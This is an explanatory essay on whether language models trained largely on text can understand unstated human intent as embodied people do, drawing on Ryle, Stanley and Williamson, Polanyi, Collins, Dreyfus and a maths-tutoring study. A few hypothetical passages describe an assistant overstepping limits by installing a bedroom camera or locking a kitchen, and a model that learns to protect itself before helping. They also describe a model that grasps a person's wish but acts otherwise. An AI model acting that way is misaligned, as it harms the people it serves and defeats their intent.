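# Can training on text give AI the understanding of human intent that people get from bodily experience?

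## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on an enormous amount of human writing to produce text, and it now often operates other software too. People also learn from writing, but they learn much of what they know about one another through bodily experience, such as handling things, getting hurt, nursing someone or working beside someone. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether this difference in how people and models learn leads to a difference in understanding. The disagreement matters in practice because people now describe a task to these programs in a sentence or two and rely on them to work out what was left unsaid.

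In April 2022, before today's chatbots, the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, held a workshop on embodiment. Embodiment means having a body that senses, acts and can come to harm, and whose states affect thought. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2022) summarised the talks in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*. They granted that every intelligent system has a body in a minimal sense, since a computer is also a physical object, but asked whether the body plays a substantial role in intelligence. Children explore places, move objects and watch what happens. The three asked whether a system that does none of this, and learns passively from a large data set, can become competent enough to handle new conditions. The workshop also discussed what the answer might mean for aligning AI with human values, a notion the summary describes as often discussed and ill-defined.

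### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer cuts a huge body of text into tokens, short chunks that are often a common word or a piece of a longer one. The tokens are run through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which predicts the next token. The training procedure compares that prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network comes to reflect grammar, facts about the world, and the ways people argue, console and complain, because these all help predict text. In its public notice on training, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the result to a sophisticated autocomplete and adds that a model does not store its text as a database would.

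Developers call a model at this point a base model. It continues a question rather than answering it, so given one exam question, it may well produce a second. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, uses the term post-training for everything that turns this predictor into an assistant.

Post-training usually starts with demonstrations. The developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to imitate them. The next stage is preference tuning, in which the model produces several answers to the same request, people judge which is better, and training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. Anthropic's reviewers judge on quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and the company also trains its models to follow written principles. The stage after that is reinforcement learning on tasks, in which the model attempts a task, receives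 a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. (Preference tuning is often a form of reinforcement learning too, with scores that come from human judgements.) *What Broke & Why* describes a version for reasoning and software tasks in which a program assigns the score by checking whether the model's answer to a maths problem matches the known answer, or whether its code passes the tests.

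These stages carry different information about what people want. Pretraining supplies descriptions of people wanting things. Preference tuning supplies people's judgments of answers, which their bodily experience can inform. A reviewer who has nursed a parent may mark down advice that overlooks the height of a chair, but the model receives only a comparison between two answers, without the memory behind it. An automatic test measures only whether the code passes.

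### What leading models learn from in late 2026

Text-only training means training on written language alone, without images, sound, or action in an environment. Leading models are no longer typically trained this way. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training material, and the summaries from 2026 show a mixture of data types. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers later releases of that model, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Those are the top brackets on the form, so the true amounts could be far larger. OpenAI used some of the recordings only as transcripts, captions or similar text. The line for other kinds of data, which would include readings of touch or movement, is blank.

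Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts text and images in the same top brackets and lists no audio or video. Google (2026) says Gemini was pretrained on web documents, code, images, audio and video, then trained on instruction data, reinforcement-learning data and human preferences. Training on text together with images, video or sound is called multimodal training.

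Developers also train models to act, though mostly inside computers. NVIDIA, the chip maker, reports that it used reinforcement learning to train one of its smaller models in mathematics, code, science, long conversations and the use of software tools over many steps. In tool use, the model issues a command, receives the result and chooses the next command. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI partly credits reinforcement learning for the model's abilities and ranks it ahead of other models at operating a computer and browsing the web. Unlike reading, such training exposes the model to the consequences of its own actions, so a file it deletes is gone at the next step, but it involves no body that can tire or be hurt.

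Robot data is still a speciality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) is a version of a general Gemini model with extra training on "embodied reasoning" tasks about space, time and physical objects. Its output is text, which other parts of a robot can use. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the robot models separately from the main Gemini line. Chinese developers are taking a similar approach. Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) describes DeepSeek and MiniMax advertising for robotics specialists, and Moonshot AI recruiting for a small internal team. The newspaper also quotes Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, on the main obstacle, which is that anyone can scrape text from the internet in bulk, but every grasp and every failed attempt by a real robot requires hardware, time and labour.

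Some well-known scientists think the gap matters a great deal. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes several who have moved from language models to "world models", systems that learn how objects and spaces behave. One of them, Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, wants a system that can "predict the consequences of its own actions".

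"Text-only" therefore describes just one part of such a model's training. Researchers can isolate the effect of text by training a model on text alone or by comparing models trained with and without images. But what they find may not apply to a system that has also been trained on a billion photographs and has spent much of its later training repairing software.

### One instruction and what it leaves out

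Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Make the flat safe for my mother, who comes home from hospital tomorrow." The assistant has photographs of the rooms and can order goods and book a handyman.

Intent is what a person wants done, including limits and purposes left unsaid. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, divides intent into parts that fit this request. The first is the immediate desire, which the model should read neither too literally nor too liberally. A very literal reader might remove the furniture because an empty room contains nothing to trip over, and a very liberal one might order a new bathroom. The second is the final goal, presumably that the mother recovers and goes on living at home. The third is the set of background standards that the sender might not mention even if asked, such as leaving the kettle where she will look for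 it. The document also calls for respecting people's right to decide matters within their own lives and paying attention to their wellbeing. It distinguishes the people whose instructions count from those whose interests count, which matters here because the person giving the order is not the one who has to live with the result.

A good response needs several kinds of knowledge. Some of it is on any checklist: taking up loose rugs, taping down cables, fitting grab rails by the toilet and the shower, and leaving a light on between the bed and the bathroom. The training data of a model trained on text will include many such lists.

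Other knowledge comes most readily from having a body. Anyone who has got up from a low, soft sofa with a weak hip remembers leaning forward, pushing down with both arms and, at the worst moment, grabbing whatever was near, which may be a side table that tips. Yet in the photographs, such a sofa looks like the safest thing in the flat. Martin Hebert, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related point when he told an interviewer, in the piece that ABC News carried, that a person whose knee hurts in the morning walks a little differently without needing to think about it. He was describing how a body controls itself, whereas the hospital case requires using the experience of one's own sore joint to understand somebody else's.

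Some limits also go unstated. The assistant should not throw out the mother's things, even if the piles of magazines in the hall are a hazard. It should not take away her privacy by putting a camera in her bedroom, even though that would make her safer in a narrow sense. An assistant could respect these limits and still forget to raise the sofa, or it could raise the sofa and install the camera. Forgetting the sofa looks like ignorance of bodies, while installing the camera looks more like a mistake about respect. Someone could argue, though, that people understand privacy partly through having bodies that others can see and handle.

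An unfamiliar situation differs enough from those in a system's training that past examples do not settle what to do. Preparing a home for an elderly patient is familiar in general, since people have written about it at length, but the particulars can make it unfamiliar. Perhaps the mother sleeps on that sofa because lying flat hurts, and the only firm handhold beside it is a bookcase full of her late husband's records. No list covers that combination. Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and with training sets of this size it is often hard to tell how far a given case is from past examples.

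Value generalisation is how values learned from some cases extend to cases outside the training. A model whose training rewarded care about injury might extend that value well, and keep the mother safe in a home that is still hers, or badly, and have the handyman lock the kitchen. The constitution describes a similar worry. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where that does the person no good, might learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that protects itself before it helps anyone. Anthropic expects training to work this way, and the constitution gives this as a reason for preferring judgement, which can adapt to cases that rules fail to anticipate, though it is less predictable. A developer who chooses judgement over rules relies on the model to judge soundly in cases its training examples don't cover.

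### The argument in five steps

The argument that text-trained models lack something they need to understand human intent depends on a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Know-how is knowledge shown in doing something well, such as cycling or calming a child. Knowledge-that is knowledge of facts that sentences can state. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made this distinction famous. A closely related idea is tacit knowledge, which guides what people do even though they cannot, or do not, put it into words. In these terms, the argument runs as follows.

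1. Following a person's intent in an unfamiliar situation draws on know-how that people gain through bodily practice.
2. That know-how differs in kind from anything language can state.
3. Training on text yields neither the know-how nor an adequate substitute for it.
4. So text-trained models will misjudge intent in unfamiliar situations.
5. The failures of value generalisation that researchers have already observed are instances of this.

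A critic can deny any one of these steps without denying the others. A critic of step 1 might say that people learn what others want mostly from talk, custom and knowing the person. A son who has never had a bad hip can still arrange the flat well for his mother if he has listened to her.

An obvious objection to step 2 is that the trouble with low sofas can be stated in a sentence, and perhaps enough sentences like it would cover everything there is to know. A defender will answer that the sentence was easy to write once somebody had noticed the problem, and that the know-how is the ability to notice such problems.

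Much of the dispute over step 3 is about what counts as "adequate". The assistant has to work out that the mother will struggle to stand up from the sofa, but it never has to stand up itself. A critic can accept that bodily know-how is special and still hold that people with bodies have written enough for a model to draw the right conclusions. Some defenders raise the more basic problem of grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it is about. They think a system cannot get this connection from words alone.

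Someone can also accept step 3 without accepting step 2. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, argued that text leaves much of what people mean unspecified. In one example, a picture shows a finger pointing at a block in a tower, and the question is whether the block can be removed without the tower falling. Moore expected a model trained on text and still images to do badly at this. That forecast concerned the systems of 2022 and is weak evidence about those of 2026. Moore accepted that enough data and a large enough network would in theory produce something indistinguishable from a human correspondent, and did not claim that models cannot learn meaning. Moore's doubts were about the resources this would take and the kinds of data the field was leaving out. On that view, developers can reduce the shortfall by adding more data and more kinds of it. If step 2 is true, however,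 no amount of additional text will supply the know-how itself.

Step 4 is the conclusion of the first three, but applying it to the leading models requires another premise. These models also learn from images and from acting in software, so the argument must add that these sources do not supply the missing know-how either. A model that lacks the know-how might still avoid the mistake by asking. Under the constitution, Claude should seek clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, and asking how the mother gets out of a chair would settle the sofa question, provided that something prompted the model to ask.

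Step 5 does not follow from the other four. It attributes particular failures to a lack of bodily experience, but those failures could have other causes. One is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Another is that a model correctly infers what the person wants but does something else. Someone could therefore accept step 4 and reject step 5, believing that the failures step 4 predicts are real but that researchers have so far recorded other kinds. To support step 5, the record would have to show a pattern that the rival explanations do not predict, such as models failing much more often on requests about chairs and hips than on requests about budgets and passwords.

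## Know-how and knowledge of facts

According to step 2 of the argument, the know-how people use to follow one another's intent differs in kind from anything language can state. Philosophers have debated a related claim since 1945, when Gilbert Ryle told the Aristotelian Society that know-how is not a form of knowledge of facts. One claim could be true without the other. Know-how might be knowledge of facts that nobody can pass on in words. It might also be a separate kind of knowledge and still leave clear enough traces in writing for a reader, or a machine, to learn it.

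### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked a picture that he called the intellectualist legend. On this picture, a person who acts intelligently does two things, first considering some truth or rule about what to do and then putting it into practice. A chef inwardly recites the recipe before cooking, and a chess player runs through the rules and maxims before moving. Ryle thought this false to ordinary experience. A witty person makes good jokes and spots bad ones without having any recipe for them, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. But Ryle's main objection was that the picture is impossible:

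1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires the agent first to consider a proposition about how to act. (A proposition is what a sentence states, for instance that low sofas are hard to get out of.)
2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. An act owes its intelligence to the considering that came before it, so the considering must be intelligent too.
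4. By the supposition, the agent must then first consider another proposition about how to do the considering, and another before that, without end.
5. Nobody could complete such a series, so nobody could ever act intelligently. People plainly do, so the supposition is false.

Ryle found the regress both in choosing a rule and in applying it. Someone about to swim out to a drowning stranger knows thousands of maxims, including recipes and rules of logic, and has to pick out a relevant one. A maxim is also too general to fit every detail of the case. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy may still command badly. Similarly, an assistant preparing the flat may have the rule "remove whatever she could trip over" and still has to see that the magazines in the hall should be moved, not thrown away. A further rule about magazines would also have to be applied. In *Acting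 Automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) concludes from the regress that some skills must work without guidance, because even following an inner instruction takes an ability to simply do things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts another version, which Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll for the 1945 lecture. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this but still does not see the connection, and adding more truths of the same sort does not help. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference means being able to reason in line with it, and that no additional piece of information provides this ability.

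Critics have mostly questioned what the regress assumes about using knowledge. Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room act on their knowledge that turning the knob and pushing opens the door, without stopping to consider any proposition. If that is right, a philosopher can hold that know-how is knowledge of facts without claiming that people consult the facts before acting. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson added in 2001 that even when people do consider a proposition, this may just happen to them, as when a driver sees a red light and brakes. When it just happens, it takes no know-how, so the regress stops there.

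Defenders of Ryle's regress argument have revised it to meet these replies. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot when reversing shows intelligence without having formed any intention to remember. People can do well or badly at using the right knowledge at the right moment, whether or not they intend to use it, and that seems to be enough to restart the regress. Intellectualists reply that if using a fact always takes further know-how, then using know-how should too, so Ryle's view faces the same regress. Julia Tanney's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that the modern debate overlooks that Ryle was rejecting a type of explanation. A theorist who replaces conscious consulting with an unconscious state that becomes active at the appropriate moment still has to explain what made the moment appropriate,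 which is what the theory was meant to explain.

The regress does seem to show that knowing facts, however many, is not enough to apply them. It does not show that the ability to apply facts comes from bodily practice, or that nobody could acquire it by reading. The regress applies equally to language models. When a developer writes a rule into a model's instructions, the rule's effect depends on how the trained network responds to it, and the network does not look up a further rule to produce that response. By Ryle's own reasoning, a model that applies instructions sensibly to new cases has more than a list of instructions.

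### Know-how as a fact grasped "practically"

For about fifty years most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted. Stanley and Williamson's 2001 article revived the opposing view, intellectualism, on which know-how is a kind of knowledge-that. They began with grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" is true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one. "Mary knows how to swim" appears to have the same structure, so it should be true if Mary knows a fact that answers the question of how she could swim. Roughly, they defined knowing how to do something as knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for you to do it. Knowing one way is enough, as when someone with a single recipe knows how to make pasta.

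Some critics reply that English grammar is a poor guide here. French speakers say that Marie "knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this sort of knowledge that never introduces a question. A more basic problem is that, even if grammar were the same everywhere, someone could have the knowledge in the definition without being able to swim. If an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner, "That is a way you could swim," the learner who believes it has that knowledge but still can't swim.

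Stanley and Williamson answered that the learner knows the right fact under the wrong "mode of presentation", or way of grasping it. Suppose that John sees in a mirror a man whose trousers are on fire, without realising that he is that man. On a common view, the beliefs "that man's trousers are burning" and "my trousers are burning" concern the same fact, but only the second would send John looking for water. They held that know-how works similarly. The learner and the swimmer both know that this is a way to swim, but the learner knows it as a spectator, while the swimmer grasps it under a practical mode of presentation, the one that guides swimming.

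John Koethe argued that this brings back the difference it was meant to remove, because grasping a way of swimming "practically" seems to be no more than knowing how to swim, which makes the definition circular. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, held that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their thesis seriously. A reader who does not already accept the thesis can treat the learner who sinks as a counterexample, without needing a special mode to explain the case away.

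Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, finds these objections largely unsuccessful as they stand and thinks Noë owes a reply to the grammatical argument. But Glick raises a different difficulty for intellectualism. A pianist in the middle of a hard passage can think of what her fingers are doing as "these movements" in a way that an observer can't quite share. She can do this because she already knows how to play the passage. This way of thinking may therefore be a result of the know-how, whereas the intellectualist needs it to be part of what the know-how consists in.

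Glick also considers and rejects several accounts of what makes the practical mode practical. One account is that it involves feeling one's limbs move. He rejects this because people know how to solve puzzles and do calculations, which involve no movement, and because some people who have lost the sense of where their limbs are have relearned how to move. Another is that it involves remembering what the action felt like. He rejects this too, because someone who last wiggled his ears years ago may have forgotten the sensation and still know how to do it.

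Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, attributes the apparent paradox to a mistaken picture of facts as things that people merely contemplate. Stanley also considered a reply that doesn't rely on the practical mode. On this reply, a swimmer knows that this is how she could swim with her body as it is now. Glick also has a counterexample to this reply, in which a skilled swimmer forgets how she swims and then watches a recording of herself from the day before. She learns that she can swim in that way with her body as it is now, but she would still sink if she tried.

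Carlotta Pavese gave the most definite account of the practical mode in 2015, when she compared it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a given system can carry out. On her account, a person grasps a way of swimming practically when they represent it in steps they can already perform. This answers the complaint that the phrase "practical mode" is obscure. It also means that people usually need time and practice to acquire the representation, and that they can't acquire it just by being told.

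So the two camps agree that hearing a fact stated at the poolside does not give someone the know-how to swim, which is the point that matters most for step 2. Intellectualists accept this even though they classify the swimmer's know-how as knowledge of a fact. Stanley argues that know-how is always expressible in a sense, since even a punch-drunk boxer who can explain nothing can act out a few moves and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." But the sentence depends on the moves, so a transcript of it would not teach anyone to box.

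After surgery for epilepsy, the patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts or events, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star while seeing it only in a mirror. Many psychologists have taken this as evidence that the brain stores skills separately from facts. Intellectualists reply that HM needed to hear the instructions again before each trial, so his performance also relied on something that words could give him. Both observations can be right, since practice improved his skill without changing the facts he could state, but he could not begin without the instructions.

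### The pianist and the ski instructor

Stanley and Williamson also denied that knowing how to do something requires being able to do it. A master pianist who loses both arms can no longer play, but she still knows how. A ski instructor may know how to perform a stunt that the instructor can't do. A review of Stanley's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that many people who accepted Ryle's distinction had confused knowing how with being able.

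Ryle's defenders describe the two cases differently. They say the pianist still has the general ability to play but has lost the means to exercise it, much as a cook still has the ability to make Christmas pudding when the shops have no sugar. They say the ski instructor knows how the stunt is done, or how a person would do it, but not how to do it personally.

The instructor is the closer comparison for the assistant preparing the flat, because the assistant never has to get up from the sofa itself. The ski instructor's case suggests that a person can know how an action goes, and where it goes wrong, without being able to perform it. But the case gives the critic of the argument only limited support, because the instructor presumably skis and has fallen often enough to know what falling is like.

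Coaching is also a skill. An instructor watching a beginner sees twenty faults and mentions the one causing the others. Knowing a list of common faults is not enough to make that choice, for the reason Ryle gave about Clausewitz. Step 2 is therefore mainly about knowing how to judge another person's situation. The fact that a text cannot teach someone to swim does not settle whether it can teach this kind of judgment.

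### What people cannot tell and what they do not tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out one familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they do it. Polanyi held that all knowledge, including the kind people put into words, rests on this tacit knowledge. Ryle's regress argument leads to a similar conclusion.

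Polanyi's remark concerns what people can tell about their own knowledge, not whether an observer could work it out and write it down. The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds with that distinction in mind.

*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the relations between people. They may be keeping a secret, assume that everybody knows, or not realise that a detail matters. A case from Collins's own research fits this category best. A team at Moscow State University spent two decades measuring the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how slowly its vibrations die away. Western laboratories struggled to reproduce the results and began to doubt them. They regained trust only after scientists from both sides had made measurements together. Text could in principle contain all knowledge of this kind, since somebody need only notice the detail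 and write it down. Much of what the assistant doesn't know in the flat is relational. For example, the daughter knows that her mother sleeps on the sofa but did not think to mention it.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of how human bodies and brains work. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to explain how, but Collins thinks scientists could in principle explain it for them. Engineers at Matsushita (now Panasonic) did something similar for bread in the 1980s. They could not get a machine to knead dough properly, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, became an apprentice to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. She noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team needed another year of trial and error to build a prototype that made the same motion. Reading the description "stretch and twist" does not give someone the physical skill, but the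 description may be enough for an adviser.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in that society. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also takes a feel for what drivers and pedestrians expect of each other. These expectations vary between cities and change over the years. The rules of a language are another example. Collins sees no way to make this knowledge explicit.

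Language models give some reason to think that text can carry a good deal of know-how. Native speakers follow rules of grammar that most of them could not state and no grammar book lists in full. Models trained on text learned to write grammatically from examples that follow these rules, without needing a complete list of them. Collins himself believes that people can learn to speak like insiders about a field through talk alone. Text is a weaker source for customs that people seldom write about, such as when helping someone who has just left hospital turns into fussing over her, and a model's training text contains nothing about how customs changed after training ended.

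This exposes a gap between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 concerns what language can *state*, but a model trained on text learns from everything the text shows, including jokes, arguments, consoling letters and advice that somebody regretted giving.

### Unstated, practised and bodily

Knowledge may be unstated, people may need practice to acquire it, and it may require a body. Discussions of know-how often conflate these three properties. Cycling is a popular but misleading example because it has all three, while other cases have only one or two.

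| Knowledge | Unstated? | Learned by practice? | Needs a body? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing on a bicycle | Yes, for nearly all riders | Yes | Yes |
| Long division | No, textbooks give the steps | Yes | No |
| A laboratory detail that nobody thought to mention | Yes | No, one remark would pass it on | No |
| What a sprained ankle feels like | Partly | No, one fall is enough | Yes, on most views |
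| A model's skill at repairing software | Yes | Yes, by reinforcement learning | No |

A neural network's knowledge is literally unstated, since none of its adjustable numbers is a sentence about how to repair software. The model can explain a repair, just as a cyclist can explain leaning into a bend, but its skill does not reside in the explanation it generates. Learning from books does not mean that a language model has only book learning, because what training produces is different from the material it uses.

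Reinforcement learning on software tasks gives a model practice without a body. This practice might produce know-how in Ryle's sense, or it might only be drill. Ryle refused to call a clock or a performing seal intelligent, however flawless its performance, because he held that an intelligent agent applies standards and does not merely satisfy them. He looked for a readiness to detect and correct lapses, to improve on successes and to learn from the examples of others. A model shows at least the first of these when it runs tests, reads the error message and tries something else within a single task. The model is often working on a fault it never rehearsed, while the seal repeats a rehearsed routine. This difference weakens the objection, which a follower of Ryle might raise, that the credit belongs to the model's developers as it does to the seal's trainer.

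Ryle's examples of know-how include arguing, joking and playing chess as well as fishing and tying knots. If step 2 means only that know-how is more than a set of facts that can be stated, it is probably true, but it also applies to many skills that need no body, some of which models appear to have. The rest of the argument needs the stronger claim that the know-how behind understanding intent is specifically bodily. Neither the regress nor Polanyi's remark supports that claim. It needs a separate argument, such as the one Hubert Dreyfus built on his account of skill.

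### Extracting what maths tutors know

If experts know more than they can tell, their recorded decisions should reflect knowledge missing from their explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can find that knowledge and put it into words.

Cho and colleagues used a collection of excerpts from 700 online maths lessons with children in the first five years of American primary school. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake, followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. The researchers who made the collection had also interviewed four expert tutors at length and condensed their thinking into three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated these steps as the best explanation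 experts could give of their own thinking. They then gave 320 of the excerpts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, and asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking process. A typical result had eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt.

In one experiment, GPT-4o used different sets of guidance to reply to 122 mistakes that had been left out of the extraction. GPT-4o also graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the extracted steps scored on average 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' own account, and 0.68 points higher than the expert teachers' actual replies. Steps that the model devised without seeing any lessons did no better than the experts' account, so the recorded behaviour made a difference.

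In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths each replied to five mistakes after reading one of the sets of guidance or none. Those without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts. The estimated gap was 0.43 points for those given the experts' own account, and it disappeared for those given the extracted steps. The extracted steps' advantage over the experts' account came almost entirely from warmer replies, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

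The evidence is limited because language models scored the replies and nobody measured whether any child learned more. Cho and colleagues had eight experienced tutors rate 40 of the replies, and the tutors' ranking agreed fairly well with the model's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). Part of the advantage may also come from clearer instructions rather than deeper knowledge, because the three steps from the interviews mostly offer options, whereas the extracted list includes a direct instruction to open with a kind word.

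General tips on handling wrong answers, taken from two university teaching sites, did about as well overall as the extracted steps, and this result weakens the claim about hidden expertise the most. The extracted steps scored higher than the two sets of tips on usefulness, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, while one set of tips scored higher on caring. When the model could draw on all 420 lessons set aside for the purpose, the extracted steps scored higher overall. With a much weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the method failed, and the experts' own account did better.

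The results still count against the strongest reading of step 2, that tacit knowledge cannot be put into words at all. A model found useful regularities in what experts did and stated them, and strangers applied them within minutes. But the tutors taught by typing, so the record contained everything the pupil received from them. A nurse who steadies a patient getting out of a chair may leave one line in the notes, and a model with only those notes would have much less to extract.

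## The claim that a body is needed to see what matters

Ryle's regress leaves open whether the know-how behind understanding intent involves the body. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, argued that it does. In 1963, while teaching at MIT, he evaluated the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were programming computers to reason with symbols. He spent the next four decades arguing that such programs lacked a sense of what matters in a situation, and that people have this sense because they have bodies, needs and skills. He drew mainly on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty.

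### Merleau-Ponty on what a situation calls for

Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty thought that people perceive what to do with things before they perceive them as neutral objects, the reverse of the order commonly assumed. Someone leaving a room, for example, is usually drawn to the way out without noticing the door. An affordance is what an object allows a given body to do with it, as a chair allows an adult to sit. Merleau-Ponty claimed that skilled people experience affordances as invitations to act, and that a body's abilities and needs determine which invitations they feel.

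In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) explains two of Merleau-Ponty's ideas. The *intentional arc* is the loop by which experience changes how things look. People who have learned their way around a city do not consult a stored map, because the streets now look like the way home or the way to work. *Maximal grip* is the body's tendency to move towards a better hold on its situation. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until she can see it well, without calculating the distance. When a tennis player is playing well, her arm goes to the right place, though she could not say at what angle she held the racket. She feels only that the stroke is getting better or worse. Merleau-Ponty compared this to a soap film, which becomes a sphere because each part responds to the forces on it, although no part contains a plan of a sphere.

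On this account, the low sofa in the mother's flat would look wrong to a nurse who has helped hundreds of patients out of chairs, without her having to recall a fact about sofas and hips. The neurologist Antonio Damasio later made a related claim about the role of bodily feeling in decisions.

### From following rules to seeing what to do

Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineering professor, supplied an account of how people come to see situations in this way. It has five stages, which Dreyfus illustrates with an adult learning to drive:

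1. A *novice* follows rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as changing to second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour.
2. An *advanced beginner* also responds to things that only examples can teach, such as the sound of an engine straining.
3. A *competent* driver notices so much that she has to choose a goal to decide what to attend to. Leaving a motorway, she considers her speed, the road surface and her hurry, and then decides whether to brake.
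4. A *proficient* driver sees at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast, but still has to work out whether to brake or ease off the accelerator.
5. An *expert* slows down in the right way without comparing the options.

Learners move from the third stage to the fourth largely through emotion. A competent driver has chosen her own plan, so a skid shakes her and a clean turn pleases her. Dreyfus held that these feelings strengthen good responses and weaken bad ones, and that learners who stay detached stop improving. Some AI researchers replied that experts still follow the beginner's rules unconsciously. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) compared this to claiming that cyclists who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

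The stages describe familiar experiences well, but they do not show that expertise depends much on having a body. Dreyfus's other example is chess, where grandmasters can play well at five to ten seconds a move and a master may distinguish about 50,000 types of position. Neither ability depends on the player's bodily movements or experience of pain. Dreyfus also described a backgammon program that reached the level of a good human tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, even though it had no feelings about losing. He thought everyday life was different because no rulebook defines success in it.

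### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes identified a difficulty in programming a machine to reason about actions in formal logic. Suppose the program contains two rules, that painting an object changes its colour and that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a box blue and then moves it to the garden, the program cannot conclude that the box is still blue, because its rules leave open whether moving an object also changes its colour. The programmer has to add a statement that it doesn't. With *M* actions and *N* properties, this takes almost *M* × *N* extra statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would require nearly 100,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reports that researchers have more or less solved this technical problem by formalising the default assumption that things stay as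 they are unless there is evidence of a change.

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for a wider problem. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant when relevance depends on context. For example, a robot that stores its knowledge as sentences must update the location of a cup when it takes the cup from a cupboard. It need not update the temperature of the room or the colour of the teapot, but if a spoon was in the cup, it must update the spoon's location too. A robot that knew as much as a person could not check every sentence each time it moved an arm, so it would have to find the few that matter without examining the rest.

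Telling the robot to consider only relevant facts does not help, because relevance changes with the task. Being able to fill the cup now matters if the robot is making tea, while the patch of shelf that the cup was covering matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. Fast retrieval does not help either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to realise that those are the things to look up.

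### Dreyfus's argument against stored facts

Dreyfus developed his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and restated it for a later generation of AI in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007). It can be set out as follows:

1. To act sensibly in everyday life, an agent must pick out the few facts that bear on the present case.
2. No list made in advance can settle which facts those are, since almost anything can matter in some situation.
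3. A system made of stored facts and rules must therefore work out what kind of situation it is in, using rules about which features to look for.
4. Those features are the right ones only in some wider context, which the system must also recognise by rules, and so on without end.
5. So a system made only of stored facts and rules cannot act sensibly in everyday life.
6. People can. They must therefore rely on something else, namely skills that a body with needs and concerns has built up by dealing with things.

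Dreyfus illustrated the second premise with betting on horses. A punter normally considers the horse's age, its past results, its jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and an experienced punter who learns either fact can recognise that it matters.

The third and fourth premises were a reply to Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory. Minsky proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, each with the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus objected that the program would need another description to recognise that it was at a birthday party, then another to apply that one, and so on. He argued that people avoid this regress because experience has already shaped what they notice. For example, a teacher in a warm classroom feels drawn to open a window and ignores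 the chalk dust in the corners.

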